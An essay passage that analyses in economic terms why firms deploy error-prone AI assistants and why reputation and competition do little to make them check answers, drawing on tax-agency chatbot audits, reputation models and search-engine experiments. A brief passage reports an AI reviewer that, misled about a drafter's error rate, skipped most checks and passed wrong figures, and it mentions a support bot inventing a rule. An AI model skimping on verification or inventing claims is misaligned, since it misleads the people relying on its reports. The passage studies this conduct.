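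The auditors also put six questions to the agency's own chatbot, Charlie, and to publicly available AI tools. Charlie answered two correctly and the public tools five, according to a committee transcript on openparliament.ca. Six questions are too few to measure an error rate, but they are enough to show that neither the assistant's accuracy nor the staff's is fixed, and that the agency's choice of assistant matters a good deal.

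An American audit found much better human service. TIGTA, which oversees the US tax service, listened to 200 recorded calls for *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026) and found inaccurate information in 14. It judged 52 calls below standard, more often because of long holds or lost connections than because of wrong answers. Errors were easier to catch in the Canadian audit, because its auditors chose the questions and knew the answers in advance, while TIGTA reviewed whatever callers happened to ask.

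Both are tax offices, whose callers can't go to a competitor, so a private firm's staff may do better. But the Canadian report points to a cause that could apply anywhere. Accuracy made up less than 9 percent of an agent's performance score, so the agency paid people to answer calls but gave little weight to whether the answers were right. A firm can end up with an unreliable assistant in the same way.

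An error-prone assistant can still benefit customers if it replaces a worse chatbot. Experts who reviewed T-Tech's conversations found at least one error in 9.3 percent of those with the new assistant, compared with 25.9 percent of those with the old bot. Δ*e* was therefore negative relative to the old bot, and the firm also saved money.

### So-so automation

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technology" for automation that displaces workers without adding much to productivity or the quality of service. MIT Sloan gives self-checkout tills and automated phone service as examples. Such technology is hardly better or cheaper than the workers it replaces, so it saves the firm little money and barely raises output.

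When customers bear most of the cost of errors, a small saving is enough to make an error-prone assistant profitable for the firm. If *s* in the worked example were only $1, the firm would still gain, though by less than 20 cents a contact, while the harm to customers would remain $7.50. Goldman Sachs's estimate for phone agents suggests that savings this small are quite possible.

Part of the saving may also be no gain to society. Acemoglu and Restrepo studied American automation from 1980 to 2016 and found that firms often automated the jobs of people who earned more than similar workers elsewhere (described in Dizikes 2026, *Study*). A firm that removes such a job saves the whole wage, including the premium, but the premium was a transfer from the firm to the worker, not a cost to society. They estimate that this targeting cancelled out 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation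 in the period.

Suppose $2 of the $5 saving in the worked example is a wage premium. Society then saves only $3 a contact. Even if the firm halved the extra error rate to 0.025, the harm of $3.75 a contact would exceed that $3, though not the $5 the firm saves. The American data end before language models came into use, and support staff in many places earn no premium, so the size of this effect for assistants is unknown. The effect can only make the social case for deployment weaker than the condition *s* > Δ*e* × *H* implies.

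### Learning, rivals and investors

A firm may deploy an assistant that loses money today because it expects to learn from using it. At T-Tech, professional assessors read 674 of the assistant's answers, and the developers wrote 14 checks for the recurring failures, such as confusing the customer who sent an invitation with the friend who received it. After the developers used ten of the checks as penalties in training, the share of answers flagged for false or rule-breaking statements fell from 12.3 to 8.1 percent, even though the assistant answered more requests. If later customers benefit from such improvements, society gains as well as the firm, and a somewhat higher error rate at the start may be worth accepting.

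The improvement came from people the company paid to look for errors, and use alone does not ensure it. When the Canadian tax agency introduced its chatbot Charlie in February 2020, it warned that Charlie was still "learning", according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025). Five years later, Charlie got four of the auditors' six questions wrong. The agency then moved it to generative AI and reported about 90 percent accuracy in tests before release, according to Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA’s $18 Million ‘Charlie’ Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*. The gain seems to have come from replacing the technology rather than from five years of use.

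Competition can increase the private benefit of deployment. If customers like instant answers and a competitor offers them, a firm without an assistant can lose customers who have never experienced an assistant's errors. If the firm in the example would lose $1 of future profit per contact by going without an assistant, deployment is worth $6 to it instead of $5. The competitor would otherwise have earned the extra dollar, so it is not a gain to society.

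Investors may push in the same direction. Opus Research argues that the best near-term use of AI in many contact centres is to help employees, such as by finding answers and summarising calls, but notes that this sounds less dramatic on an earnings call than cutting the workforce. Companies that build assistants also have reasons to show results. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts expected the largest cloud companies to invest $667 billion in 2026, 62 percent more than the year before. After spending that much, a company will want to show that the public uses what it built, and an AI answer at the top of a search page is a good way to do that. The link between this investment and any particular launch is only a reasonable guess.

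### Are managers simply mistaken?

A simpler explanation is that managers think assistants are more accurate than they are, or install them because other firms have. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) blame a "pervasive pro-automation ideology" as well as bad incentives. Opus Research describes "the vague belief" that anything labeled AI must be cheaper.

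Even people with direct experience of AI tools can misjudge them. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites a study in which experienced software developers predicted that AI would make them 24 percent faster. Afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had made them 19 percent slower. The tools date from early 2025, and Lijo shows that the same data can give a slowdown of 19 or 24 percent depending on how one averages, but the developers were wrong about the direction of the effect in either case. A manager with less direct experience of a chatbot could easily misjudge it more.

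Ordinary performance figures may lead firms to trust an assistant too much. If people are satisfied with failed conversations, as the raters in *GAUGE* often were, a manager who relies on satisfaction scores will think the assistant works. Too much trust can also look like efficiency. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked short business briefs that another model had drafted. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. Although the reviewer was an AI rather than a manager, a firm that recorded only time spent would have counted the reduced checking as progress.

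A survey of German tax advisers is evidence against the idea that managers overrate AI in general. In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) asked the advisers what share of the work in their profession machines could do. The advisers' estimates were well below those of a federal research institute, which put the share at 100 percent for tax clerks and 62 percent for tax advisers. Advisers who saw the institute's figures became more interested in adopting AI. The survey doesn't rule out that managers overrate the accuracy of chatbots, because it covered only what machines could do in principle.

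Some firms also clearly know about the errors. T-Tech measured them before deciding, and Google prints a warning under its own answers. By Lijo's formula, a firm can be 95 percent sure that its error rate is below 1 percent if it checks about 300 answers and finds no errors. A large company could easily check that many, so one that copies its competitors instead has decided that it doesn't much need to know its error rate.

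The worked example suggests that overconfidence about accuracy is hardly needed to explain deployment. A manager who believes the extra error rate is 0.01 when it is really 0.05 expects errors to cost 17 cents a contact instead of 83. With a saving of $5 per contact, she deploys the assistant either way, so correcting her belief would not change her decision. A mistake about the saving matters much more. If computing, oversight and transfers to staff consume all but 50 cents of the $5, the firm loses 33 cents on every contact after error costs.

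The two explanations therefore predict different responses to new evidence. A manager who overestimated the saving should change course once the accounts show the actual saving, as some firms have. If the estimate was right, the manager will keep using the assistant even after reading a damning audit of its answers, unless something also raises the firm's own cost per error.

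## When does reputation make a firm check its answers?

Suppose a website sells an answer to a traveller who will never come back. It could pay someone $1 to check the answer before sending it. The traveller can't see whether anyone did, and the website will already have his money if the answer turns out to be false. Since checking would earn the website nothing, it doesn't pay for it.

The traveller can work this out before he pays, so he will offer only what an unchecked answer is worth to him, even if he would pay $2 more for a checked one. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) reaches this result for any product whose quality buyers can't judge beforehand. Buyers expect the worst, so the firm doesn't fool anyone, but the better product disappears from the market.

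They then ask whether repeat sales could solve the problem without courts. To favour reputation as much as possible, they assume that customers tell one another at once when a firm cheats and never trust it again. Even that isn't enough if competitors push the price down to the cost of a checked answer, because a firm then has no future profit to lose by cheating.

### Why quality needs a price above cost

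Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, works out how far above cost the price must be. Let an unchecked answer cost the firm *c*₀ and a checked one *c*₁, let the price be *p*, and let *i* be the interest rate from one purchase to the next. A firm that always checks earns *p* − *c*₁ on every sale, which is worth (1 + *i*)/*i* times that amount today. A firm that stops checking earns *p* − *c*₀ once and then loses its customers. Checking is the better choice if

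(1 + *i*)/*i* × (*p* − *c*₁) ≥ *p* − *c*₀, which simplifies to *p* ≥ *c*₁ + *i*(*c*₁ − *c*₀)

Suppose an unchecked answer costs $1, a checked one costs $2, and the interest rate is 10 percent. The price must then be at least $2.10 for the firm to keep checking. At that price, earning 10 cents a sale forever is worth $1.10 today, the same as the firm would make by cheating once. At $2.05, the honest firm's profits would be worth only 55 cents, while cheating would bring in $1.05.

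The extra 10 cents is the reputation rent, the future profit that a firm loses if customers catch it supplying low quality. New firms can't win customers by slightly undercutting the price, because customers have no reason to trust a newcomer. A new firm must at first sell checked answers for $1, the price of unchecked ones. It loses $1 on the first sale, and the 10 cents it earns on each later sale is just enough to repay that loss at 10 percent interest. Klein and Leffler add that firms may also compete by spending money on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as a brand. Customers can then take heavy advertising as a sign that a firm has something to lose.

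In the 1980 working-paper version, Shapiro shows that *i* can stand for more than the interest rate. If customers discover the quality only after several purchases, the premium grows roughly in proportion to the delay, which matters for a refund policy that a customer doesn't test for months. If customers discover the quality only with some probability, the premium is divided by that probability. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the 10-cent premium becomes $1 and the price of a checked answer rises to $3.

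Search engine users pay nothing, but the same reasoning applies because the firm loses advertising income when a user leaves. The firm's incentive depends on *M*, the future profit from a customer. In the previous section's worked example, the $1 reviewer saved the firm 0.04 × 0.3 × 0.2 × *M* per contact in lost business (the errors prevented, times the share noticed, times the share of those customers who leave). Reputation alone would justify paying for the reviewer only if a customer were worth at least $417, and the customer in the example was worth $200.

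### A model of hidden checking

Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, apply this theory to assistants. In their model, operators buy answers from a developer's model, check them as much as they like, and resell them. An operator announces its price *p* and which developer's model it uses. That model costs the operator a fee *k* per answer and has a fabrication risk of *h*₀ if nobody checks. The operator then chooses how much effort *e* to spend on checking each answer, and users can't see that choice. (Here *e* stands for effort, not for errors.) The fabrication risk is

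*h* = *h*₀ × exp(−*βe*)

where *β* measures how well checking works. With *β* at 0.70, each unit of effort roughly halves the remaining risk. The cost of effort, *c*(*e*), rises ever more steeply, because the easy mistakes go first.

A user who receives a fabrication notices it and leaves for good. Both sides value the next period at a fraction *δ* of the present one. Each user is therefore worth *V* = (*p* − *k* − *c*(*e*)) / (1 − *δ*(1 − *h*)) to the operator, which is the profit per period adjusted for how long the user is likely to stay. The operator checks if

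*c*(*e*) ≤ *δ* × (*h*₀ − *h*) × *V*

The left side is what the operator saves by skipping the check once. The right side is the added risk of losing the user, multiplied by what the user would have been worth from the next period on. Competition lowers the price until the two sides are equal, so the minimum price at which users can count on effort *e* is

*p* = *k* + *c*(*e*) × (1 + *R*), where *R* = [1 − *δ*(1 − *h*)] / [*δ*(*h*₀ − *h*)]

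The user pays for the model and the checking, plus a rent of *c*(*e*) × *R* that keeps the operator honest. If the future counts for nothing (*δ* = 0), the operator makes no effort and the price falls to *k*, as in the traveller's case.

Iyidogan and Ozkes then introduce two kinds of user. In their numerical example, a low-stakes user gains 1 from a correct answer and loses 1.5 from a fabrication, while a high-stakes user gains 3 and loses 10. Cutting the risk of a fabrication from 10 to 5 percent is therefore worth 0.125 to the low-stakes user and 0.65 to the high-stakes user. All users buy the same service, and competition selects the one that gives the average user the most over time. This leads to the main result, that operators make more effort when the share of high-stakes users is larger.

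The model predicts more checking, and higher prices, for assistants in law and medicine. Xu and colleagues found that cited pages supported AI Overviews best on health topics, which fits this prediction, although Google charges nothing for the Overviews. The model also implies that if most users of a general-purpose assistant have little at stake, the few who ask about a drug dose get only the level of checking that suits everyone else.

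Operators can also reduce risk by buying a better model. In the example, the cheap model has a 20 percent base risk and a fee of 0.05, while the better one has a 13 percent risk and a fee of 0.30. Operators use the cheap model and check more when high-stakes users make up less than about 26 percent of the market. Above that share, they buy the better model.

Iyidogan and Ozkes report that effort levels off at about 1.97, where the fabrication rate "falls below 0.02", but their own formula gives 0.20 × exp(−0.70 × 1.97), or about 5 percent. Even with the cleaner model, the rate would be 3.3 percent. Cutting the rate from 20 percent to 2 percent would take effort of about 3.3, which costs nearly three times as much. The error doesn't affect the theorem, but it makes reputation look more effective in the example than it is.

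### What happens when users miss most errors?

The model assumes that users notice every fabrication. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, drops that assumption. Suppose users notice only a share *d* of fabrications and leave only when they notice one, though an unnoticed fabrication does them just as much harm. The rent term becomes

*R* = [1 − *δ*(1 − *dh*)] / [*δd*(*h*₀ − *h*)]

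When *d* is lower, the operator loses less by skipping a check, so a higher price is needed to keep it checking. Users also stay longer, which makes each of them more valuable, but this offsets only a small part of the increase.

The table uses the paper's parameters (*δ* = 0.95, *β* = 0.70, *c*(*e*) = *e*²/8 and the cheap model) and sets effort to 1, which cuts the fabrication risk from 20 to about 10 percent. Before paying, a low-stakes user values this service at 0.75 per answer and a high-stakes user at 1.71.

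| Share of fabrications noticed (*d*) | Minimum price | Left over for a low-stakes user | Left over for a high-stakes user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 1.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 1.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | −0.20 | 0.76 |
| 0.05 | 1.61 | −0.85 | 0.10 |

When users notice one fabrication in ten, low-stakes users lose more from the service than they gain. They stop using it once *d*, the share of fabrications users notice, falls below about 0.14, and high-stakes users stop once *d* falls below about 0.05.

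A low-stakes user then does better with unchecked answers, which are worth 0.50 to him and cost 0.05. Going without checking is still a loss, because it would be worth 0.25 to him and costs only 0.125 per answer. He would gladly pay for it if he could see it done. Reputation fails here because he can't see it, and the rent that would keep the operator honest is far larger than the cost of checking.

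The table still overstates the effect of reputation, because it assumes that everyone who notices a fabrication leaves. If 30 percent notice and only 20 percent of those leave, as in the previous section's example, the operator loses a customer over 6 percent of fabrications. The minimum price is then 1.39, which only high-stakes users would pay. Search users whose phones open Google by default may be even less likely to leave.

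These figures come from an invented example, and a different cost of checking would move the thresholds, but the general pattern would hold. Part of the minimum price for honest checking is inversely proportional to *d*, so halving an already low detection rate nearly doubles that price. Reputation is therefore a reasonable safeguard for opening times but a very poor one for claims about strangers, where errors are much less likely to be detected.

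### Careful firms make errors too

Even a user who notices every error learns little from a single one. Suppose she thinks an operator is equally likely to be careless, with a 20 percent risk of fabricating each answer, or careful, with a 10 percent risk. After one fabrication, she should raise her estimate of the chance that it is careless from 50 percent to about 67 percent. If the first answer is correct instead, she should lower her estimate only to about 47 percent.

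The gap between real assistants can be smaller. Google's overviews improved from 85 to 91 percent correct between the two rounds of Oumi's test. At those rates, a user who asks ten questions has a 20 percent chance of getting only correct answers from the older system and a 39 percent chance from the newer one. Many people could use both for a week and still not know which was better.

Users who leave after the first error will abandon many careful operators. In the example above, an operator that checks its answers still loses one user in ten each period. But if users are more forgiving, operators have less reason to check. Shapiro treats forgiving customers like quality that is hard to detect, since both raise the premium.

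Reputation can reward quality even when buyers judge it imperfectly after using the product. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, finds that better firms still end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in new ones. But Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, finds that reputation works only imperfectly because the reward for quality comes late. If sellers choose their quality once and for all, buyers can correctly expect lower quality than if they could see it directly.

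Word of mouth could make up for what each user misses. Klein and Leffler note that word of mouth works better for large firms, because a customer's friends and family have probably bought from the same one, so it should help with Google. An assistant, though, writes its answers on the spot, so two friends who compare notes may have seen different ones. Users did share screenshots of strange overviews in May 2024, and customers of the code editor Cursor compared notes in 2025 after its support bot invented a rule. But people are far more likely to share a funny or infuriating answer than one with a slightly wrong date.

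### When "AI" takes the blame

Reputation also gives a firm a reason to check only if customers blame the right firm. Klein and Leffler assume that customers know who made each product. If they don't, a bad product reduces sales across the industry, and its maker bears only part of the loss. If customers blamed five firms' assistants equally for every fabrication, each firm would bear a fifth of the sales lost to its own assistant's fabrications, and its incentive to check would shrink accordingly.

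This could happen with assistants. The warning on Google's overviews is about "AI responses", not Google's responses in particular. A user who concludes from a false answer that AI makes things up has little reason to try another company's assistant or to believe a company that promises better. It is uncertain how many users think this way, but paying to check answers does little to help a firm keep or attract those who do.

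*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) is the standard analysis of group reputation. People see any one member's record only imperfectly, so they also judge a member by how the group has behaved. Members of a group with a good reputation therefore have something worth protecting. When the group's reputation is bad, people distrust even members who behave well, so members have little reason to behave well, and their bad behaviour then justifies the distrust.

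A bad reputation can also last. In the 1993 working-paper version, Tirole considers a single period in which cheating is unusually profitable. Those who cheat then have tarnished records and less to lose, so they keep cheating. Newcomers with clean records are distrusted because of their elders' cheating, and if the distrust lasts long enough, they do better by cheating too. The group's reputation may never recover, although Tirole offers this as an example, not a general result. Similarly, firms that release a much more accurate assistant today may have to overcome people's memories of the assistants of 2023 and 2024.

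Tirole's other case is more encouraging. A car buyer doesn't know which worker fitted the brakes, but the manufacturer can find out and dismiss him, so the worker has a reason to be careful. Airline passengers don't usually know which developer built the airline's chatbot, but the airline does and can switch to another. Developers could therefore care about their reputation with operators even if passengers don't know who they are. This works only if the airline measures the chatbot's errors. In Tirole's model, a firm that can't observe its workers' conduct can't build a reputation for quality.

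### Reputations that firms run down

A firm with a good reputation may stop working to keep it, because one error does little to lower users' confidence in it. Suppose again that a careless operator has a 20 percent risk of fabrication and a careful one 10 percent. If a user is 99 percent sure that an operator is careful, one fabrication lowers her confidence to 98 percent. If she is only 50 percent sure, her confidence falls to 33 percent.

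*Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) builds on two earlier models in which a firm has less reason to work as customers become surer about it. In Bengt Holmström's model, a firm works hard so that customers will overestimate its ability, and its incentive fades as they learn how able it is. In George Mailath and Larry Samuelson's model, a competent firm works to distinguish itself from an incompetent one that never tries. Once customers are nearly convinced that it is competent, further results barely change their minds, so it stops trying. Customers foresee this, which makes a very good reputation less valuable, so a firm just short of one has less reason to work towards it.

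Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn assume instead that quality lasts for a while once a firm has invested in it. In an earlier version of their work, the result depends on how customers learn about quality. If they learn from breakdowns that only a bad product suffers, a firm with a good name has the most to lose and keeps investing, while a firm with a bad name stops. If they learn from breakthroughs that only a good product achieves, firms invest until they have built a reputation and then stop.

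An assistant's errors resemble breakdowns, since people are more likely to remark on a false answer than on a correct one, but good assistants also make errors. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn show that when evidence is mixed in this way and investment is cheap enough, there is an equilibrium in which firms with low reputations invest and the most trusted firms don't. A low-reputation firm gains little at first from better quality, but it invests because it expects to gain more as customers come to trust it.

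On this account, a bad answer does less damage to a search engine that people have trusted for twenty years than to a new competitor. However, the measurements don't clearly show that Google is making less effort because of its reputation. Between Oumi's two rounds of measurements, Google's overviews became more accurate but harder to check. That is roughly what we would expect if users noticed wrong answers more often than weak citations, but a change of model could have caused both.

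### Where customers can see the record

Reputation seems to discipline sellers when their records are public. On the auction site eBay, buyers rate each sale and anyone can read a seller's past ratings. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed sellers over time and found that after a seller's first negative rating, weekly sales went from growing by 5 percent to shrinking by 8 percent. Later negative ratings arrived 25 percent faster than the first and hurt sales much less.

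The faster arrival suggests that sellers take less care once they have lost a clean record, as Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's breakdown case predicts. It could also be that buyers complain more readily about a seller who already has a bad mark. To check this, a student compared first and second negative comments without knowing which was which, and judged the second nastier in 51 percent of cases, about what chance would produce. Sellers with lower reputations were also more likely to leave the site, and their ratings worsened just before they left. The data can't fully separate the effect of the rating from whatever caused it, since a seller who was already getting careless would lose sales and collect complaints at the same time.

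An eBay buyer usually knows whether the parcel arrived and contained what the seller promised, and can leave a complaint beside the seller's name for the next buyer to see. But many users of an AI assistant can't tell when an answer is false, and those who can have no public record of past errors to add to or consult before the next question.

### What the Bard error cost Alphabet

The most famous case of a firm apparently being punished for a false AI answer is Google's, in February 2023. Google had posted an advertisement in which Bard, its new chatbot, credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken them in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake, and *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (Coulter and Bensinger, 2023) reported that Google's parent company lost $100 billion in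 market value in a day. The shares fell by as much as 9 percent and closed down 7.68 percent, according to The National's *Google Bard error wipes $100bn from Alphabet's market cap* (2023).

Some headlines, such as *A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023), blamed the whole loss on the error. But Google's launch event that day also disappointed investors, because it gave no details of when Bard would become part of search. Microsoft had announced a day earlier that its Bing search engine already included ChatGPT's technology. The analysts whom Coulter and Bensinger quote talked mostly about Google falling behind. If that was what worried investors, the fall in the share price gave Google a reason to release its assistant sooner, not to check it more carefully.

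Alphabet's shares soon fell further, by 18 percent in all, according to The Irish Times' *Rumours of Google's search engine demise have been greatly exaggerated* (2023), but the loss didn't last. In May, Google presented new AI tools at its developer conference, and within about a week the shares had risen 12 percent. Fortune (2023) reported that the rise added $160 billion in value and made up the ground Alphabet had lost to similar companies that year. By August, data from several analytics firms suggested that Bing had taken no market share from Google.

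A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years, so it should have stayed lower if they expected a lasting loss of customers. The recovery is some evidence that they came to expect no such loss, though much else affected technology shares in those months. It is little evidence of how users respond to errors, because Google had only just introduced Bard and was still recruiting outside testers. The error was also unusually likely to be caught, since journalists were examining one answer in an advertisement that drew more than a million views on Twitter. Google launched AI Overviews in the United States fifteen months later.

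## Why do search users not leave when answers are wrong?

A Google user who catches a false answer can switch to another search engine within seconds for free, which is why Google has long argued that competition is "only a click away". Yet Google still handles about 90 percent of the world's web searches, and the 2023 data showed no drift to Bing after the Bard error. In the condition for profitable deployment, *q* is the chance that a customer who notices an error leaves. If *q* is close to zero for search, Google loses almost nothing even from the errors that people catch.

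Switching costs are the usual explanation for why customers stay with a seller. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) traces these costs to any investment in the current seller that a customer would have to repeat with a new one. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) includes the effort of learning a new product and loyalty schemes such as frequent-flyer programmes. Some switching costs are psychological, because people come to prefer what they have already chosen.

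Switching costs can be large even when switching looks easy. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study of breakfast cereal in which households behaved as if changing brands cost them $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands. Nobody has to learn how to use a new cereal, so most of that cost presumably reflects habit, inattention or doubts about the other brand.

### Exploiting old customers and attracting new ones

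In Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model, a customer buys twice, and changing firms in between costs her *σ*. Two identical firms can each serve her at a cost of *c* per purchase. The firm she chose first can charge her *c* + *σ* the second time, because its rival won't go below *c* and she would have to pay *σ* to move. Both firms foresee this profit, so they cut the price of her first purchase to *c* − *σ* to win her. If *c* is $10 and *σ* is $3, she pays $7 and then $13, for a total of $20, the same as without switching costs.

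Klemperer warns that in most models, switching costs raise profits and make customers worse off, because firms concentrate on the customers they already have and don't try very hard to win their rivals' customers.

A search engine doesn't charge its locked-in users, but it can show them more advertisements or spend less on checking answers. It also offers new and old users much the same page, so it must compromise between exploiting the old ones and attracting the new ones. Klemperer calls the result the "fat-cat" effect, in which firms with many existing customers set higher prices because they have more to gain from those customers than from winning new ones.

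The same reasoning applies to quality. Suppose a search engine would save $1 per user per year by skipping checks but lose two million potential new users, each worth $20. An engine with 100 million locked-in users saves at least $100 million and loses $40 million, so it skips the checks. An engine with 10 million locked-in users and 10 million potential new ones saves at most $20 million and loses $40 million, so it keeps checking.

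According to the theory, the large engine should gradually lose share to the small one. Instead, Google's share of American searches rose from 80 percent in 2009 to nearly 90 percent in 2020. One reason may be that most new users' phones and browsers come with Google as the default, so Google doesn't have to win those users with better answers. It pays about $26 billion a year to be the default. So firms do compete for new users, but much of the money they spend goes to the companies that make phones and browsers.

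### Paying people to try Bing

Users might stay with a default search engine because switching is a nuisance, because they never think about it, or because the default keeps them from learning what the alternative is like. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran an experiment that separates these explanations. In March and April 2024 they recruited Americans who used the Chrome or Edge browser on a computer, and 2,354 installed an extension that recorded their searches. The analysis covers the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. About 96 percent of them were Google users, whom the researchers randomly assigned to four groups.

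| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's later share of the group's searches |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed people how to change their bookmarks | About 1% |
| Active choice | Asked people which search engine they wanted and helped them set it | About 2.5% |
| Switch bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose | 22% |
| Default change | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left people alone | 40% |

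Only 1.2 percent of Google users in the active-choice group chose Bing, even with the settings page open and instructions in front of them, which shows that a few clicks are not much of an obstacle to switching. Allcott and colleagues estimate that switching itself costs users less than half a cent per two weeks.

People in the switch-bonus group faced the same choice, but many had by then used Bing for two weeks. Of those who had switched for the $10, 33 percent kept Bing when the payments stopped. Among those who kept it and answered a later survey, 66 percent said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57 percent said they had got used to it. People therefore learn how good a search engine is partly by using it, and a default protects Google by keeping its users from trying the alternative.

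The default-change group spent much less time on Bing before the payment ended but ended up using it more, because nobody reminded them to switch back. When the researchers asked people who were still on Bing why, 42 percent said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort, and 38 percent said they wanted to stay. A default can therefore act as a switching cost even when changing it takes a few clicks, because the user has to think of changing it.

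Allcott and colleagues combine these effects in a formula for the share of people who use the search engine that is not their default:

share = (1 − *φ*) × *S*(*g* − *σ*)

Here *φ* is the fraction of people who never reconsider their default, estimated at 34 percent. *g* is how much better people believe the other engine is, in dollars per two weeks, and is negative if they believe it is worse. *σ* is the switching cost, in the same units. *S*(*x*) is the share of people whose personal taste for their default is worth less than *x*. Improving Bing does not change the formula's result unless people find out, because *g* depends on what they believe.

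### How much of Google's share is preference?

The researchers then used the estimated model to predict what share of Google and Bing searches on American computers would go to Google if each obstacle disappeared.

| What the model removes | Google's share |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.9% |
| Inattention and switching costs | 89.1% |
| Mistaken beliefs about quality | 79.7% |
| All of these | 75.8% |

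Most of Google's share, about 76 of the 89 points, therefore reflects preference. Correcting mistaken beliefs alone would remove 9.2 points. Removing only inattention and switching costs would slightly raise Google's share, because some people who use Bing by default on Edge would rather have Google. About four more points would disappear only if both changes were made together, because someone who wrongly thinks Bing is bad stays with Google even when asked to choose, and someone who never thinks about the choice stays even if Bing is good.

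Some people strongly prefer Google to Bing, while others have only a very weak preference. Offering people $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised its share to 31 percent, and offering $25 raised it to only 74 percent. The median Chrome user would want $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and $2.99 after getting to know it. That 21-cent difference changes which search engine many people choose, because so many are close to indifferent.

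These results come from paid survey-takers on desktop computers, and switching may be harder on phones. Microsoft supplied data, three authors used to work at Microsoft Research, and a fourth has done litigation consulting for Google. The most important limitation for this question is that the model assumes people correctly judge the quality of the search engine they already use. If Google's users miss most of its false answers, they will overrate it, and some of what the model counts as preference will come from that mistaken belief.

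### When the results get worse

The experiment also tested directly whether people leave when quality falls. For half of the Google users who were offered $10, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results on each page, putting the worst first. These users noticed the poor quality, rating Bing 0.37 points lower overall, on a scale from −2 to 2, than users who saw the normal order. They also clicked the top result much less often.

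When the two weeks ended and users had to choose a search engine, the reversed results lowered Bing's share by only 3.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Since about a third of the people who tried Bing stayed with it, Bing lost roughly one in ten of those who would otherwise have stayed. The margin of error allows a loss of up to nine points, or about one in four. Inattention can't explain the weak response, because the survey had just asked everybody to choose. By the model's estimate, avoiding the reversed results was worth 2 cents per two weeks to users, although nearly a third of Google users would switch search engines for a dollar.

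Few users left when their search results were reversed, even though they could see that the results were poor. Many therefore seem unlikely to leave over false answers, since they mostly don't notice those errors. The two cases do differ, because users with misordered results can still find the right link by scrolling down.

Google ran a similar test on its own search engine in 2020, studying what would happen if it made its results worse. The study was part of the evidence when a US federal court ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising, as Jenner & Block's *Client Alert* summarises. The court concluded from the study that a significant drop in quality "would not result in a significant loss of revenues". It treated this as a sign of monopoly power, because a firm with serious competitors would lose customers if it let its product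 get worse.

Ryan Moulton, an engineer who has worked on Google's search rankings for more than 18 years, disputed the court's account in a reply on X. Search Engine Roundtable quotes him: "This isn't true. When search results are worse, people attempt fewer tasks." If he is right, Google loses searches when results are bad, even if nobody moves to a competitor. People might stop asking Google about medicines, for example, while still using it to find shops.

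The International Center for Law and Economics, a research group, has also criticised the ruling. But its paper *A Critical Analysis of the Google Search Antitrust Decision* credits the judge with taking Google's counterarguments seriously and rejecting several of the plaintiffs' claims.

The court and Moulton could both be right, because revenue can hold up even when use falls. In the Bing experiment, reversing the results roughly doubled clicks on advertisements, from about 1.7 to 3.6 percent of searches. When the ordinary links were poor, some people clicked the paid ones instead. A search engine could therefore lose some of its users' tasks and still earn as much as before, at least for a while.

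Google's study is therefore good evidence that worse results would not quickly have cut its revenue. It can't show whether people stayed because they were inattentive, didn't notice, or thought the alternatives were even worse. It is also only indirect evidence about false statements, because it predates AI Overviews by four years and concerns the quality of search results in general.

### Two weeks without AI Overviews

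Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment similar to the Bing study, but they removed AI Overviews instead of making search results worse. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a computer and followed each for two weeks in January and February 2026. A browser extension left the search page unchanged for 396 of them, hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up for 374, and sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search page. More than 95 percent of the people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

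Google produced an overview for about 42 percent of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times when the extension hid it, a reduction of 38 percent. Overviews also raised the share of searches that ended without such a click from 54 to 72 percent. The groups behaved alike on searches for which Google produced no overview, as expected if hiding the overviews caused the difference. In a revised version from June 2026, the reduction in clicks is 39.8 percent, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

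The effect came from overviews at the top of the page. Hiding overviews that Google had placed lower down made no difference, although Google may place them lower for different kinds of questions. Links inside the overviews made up little of the loss, since Agarwal and Sen report in a later article that these links received about 8 percent of all clicks. People who clicked through spent as long on the websites whether or not overviews were present, which is evidence against Google's claim that overviews send publishers fewer but better visits.

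Nothing else changed measurably. People clicked on about two advertisements per hundred searches with or without an overview. Those who saw overviews did not search more often than those who didn't. Both groups gave the same ratings, about four out of five, for their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding it.

### What Google gains

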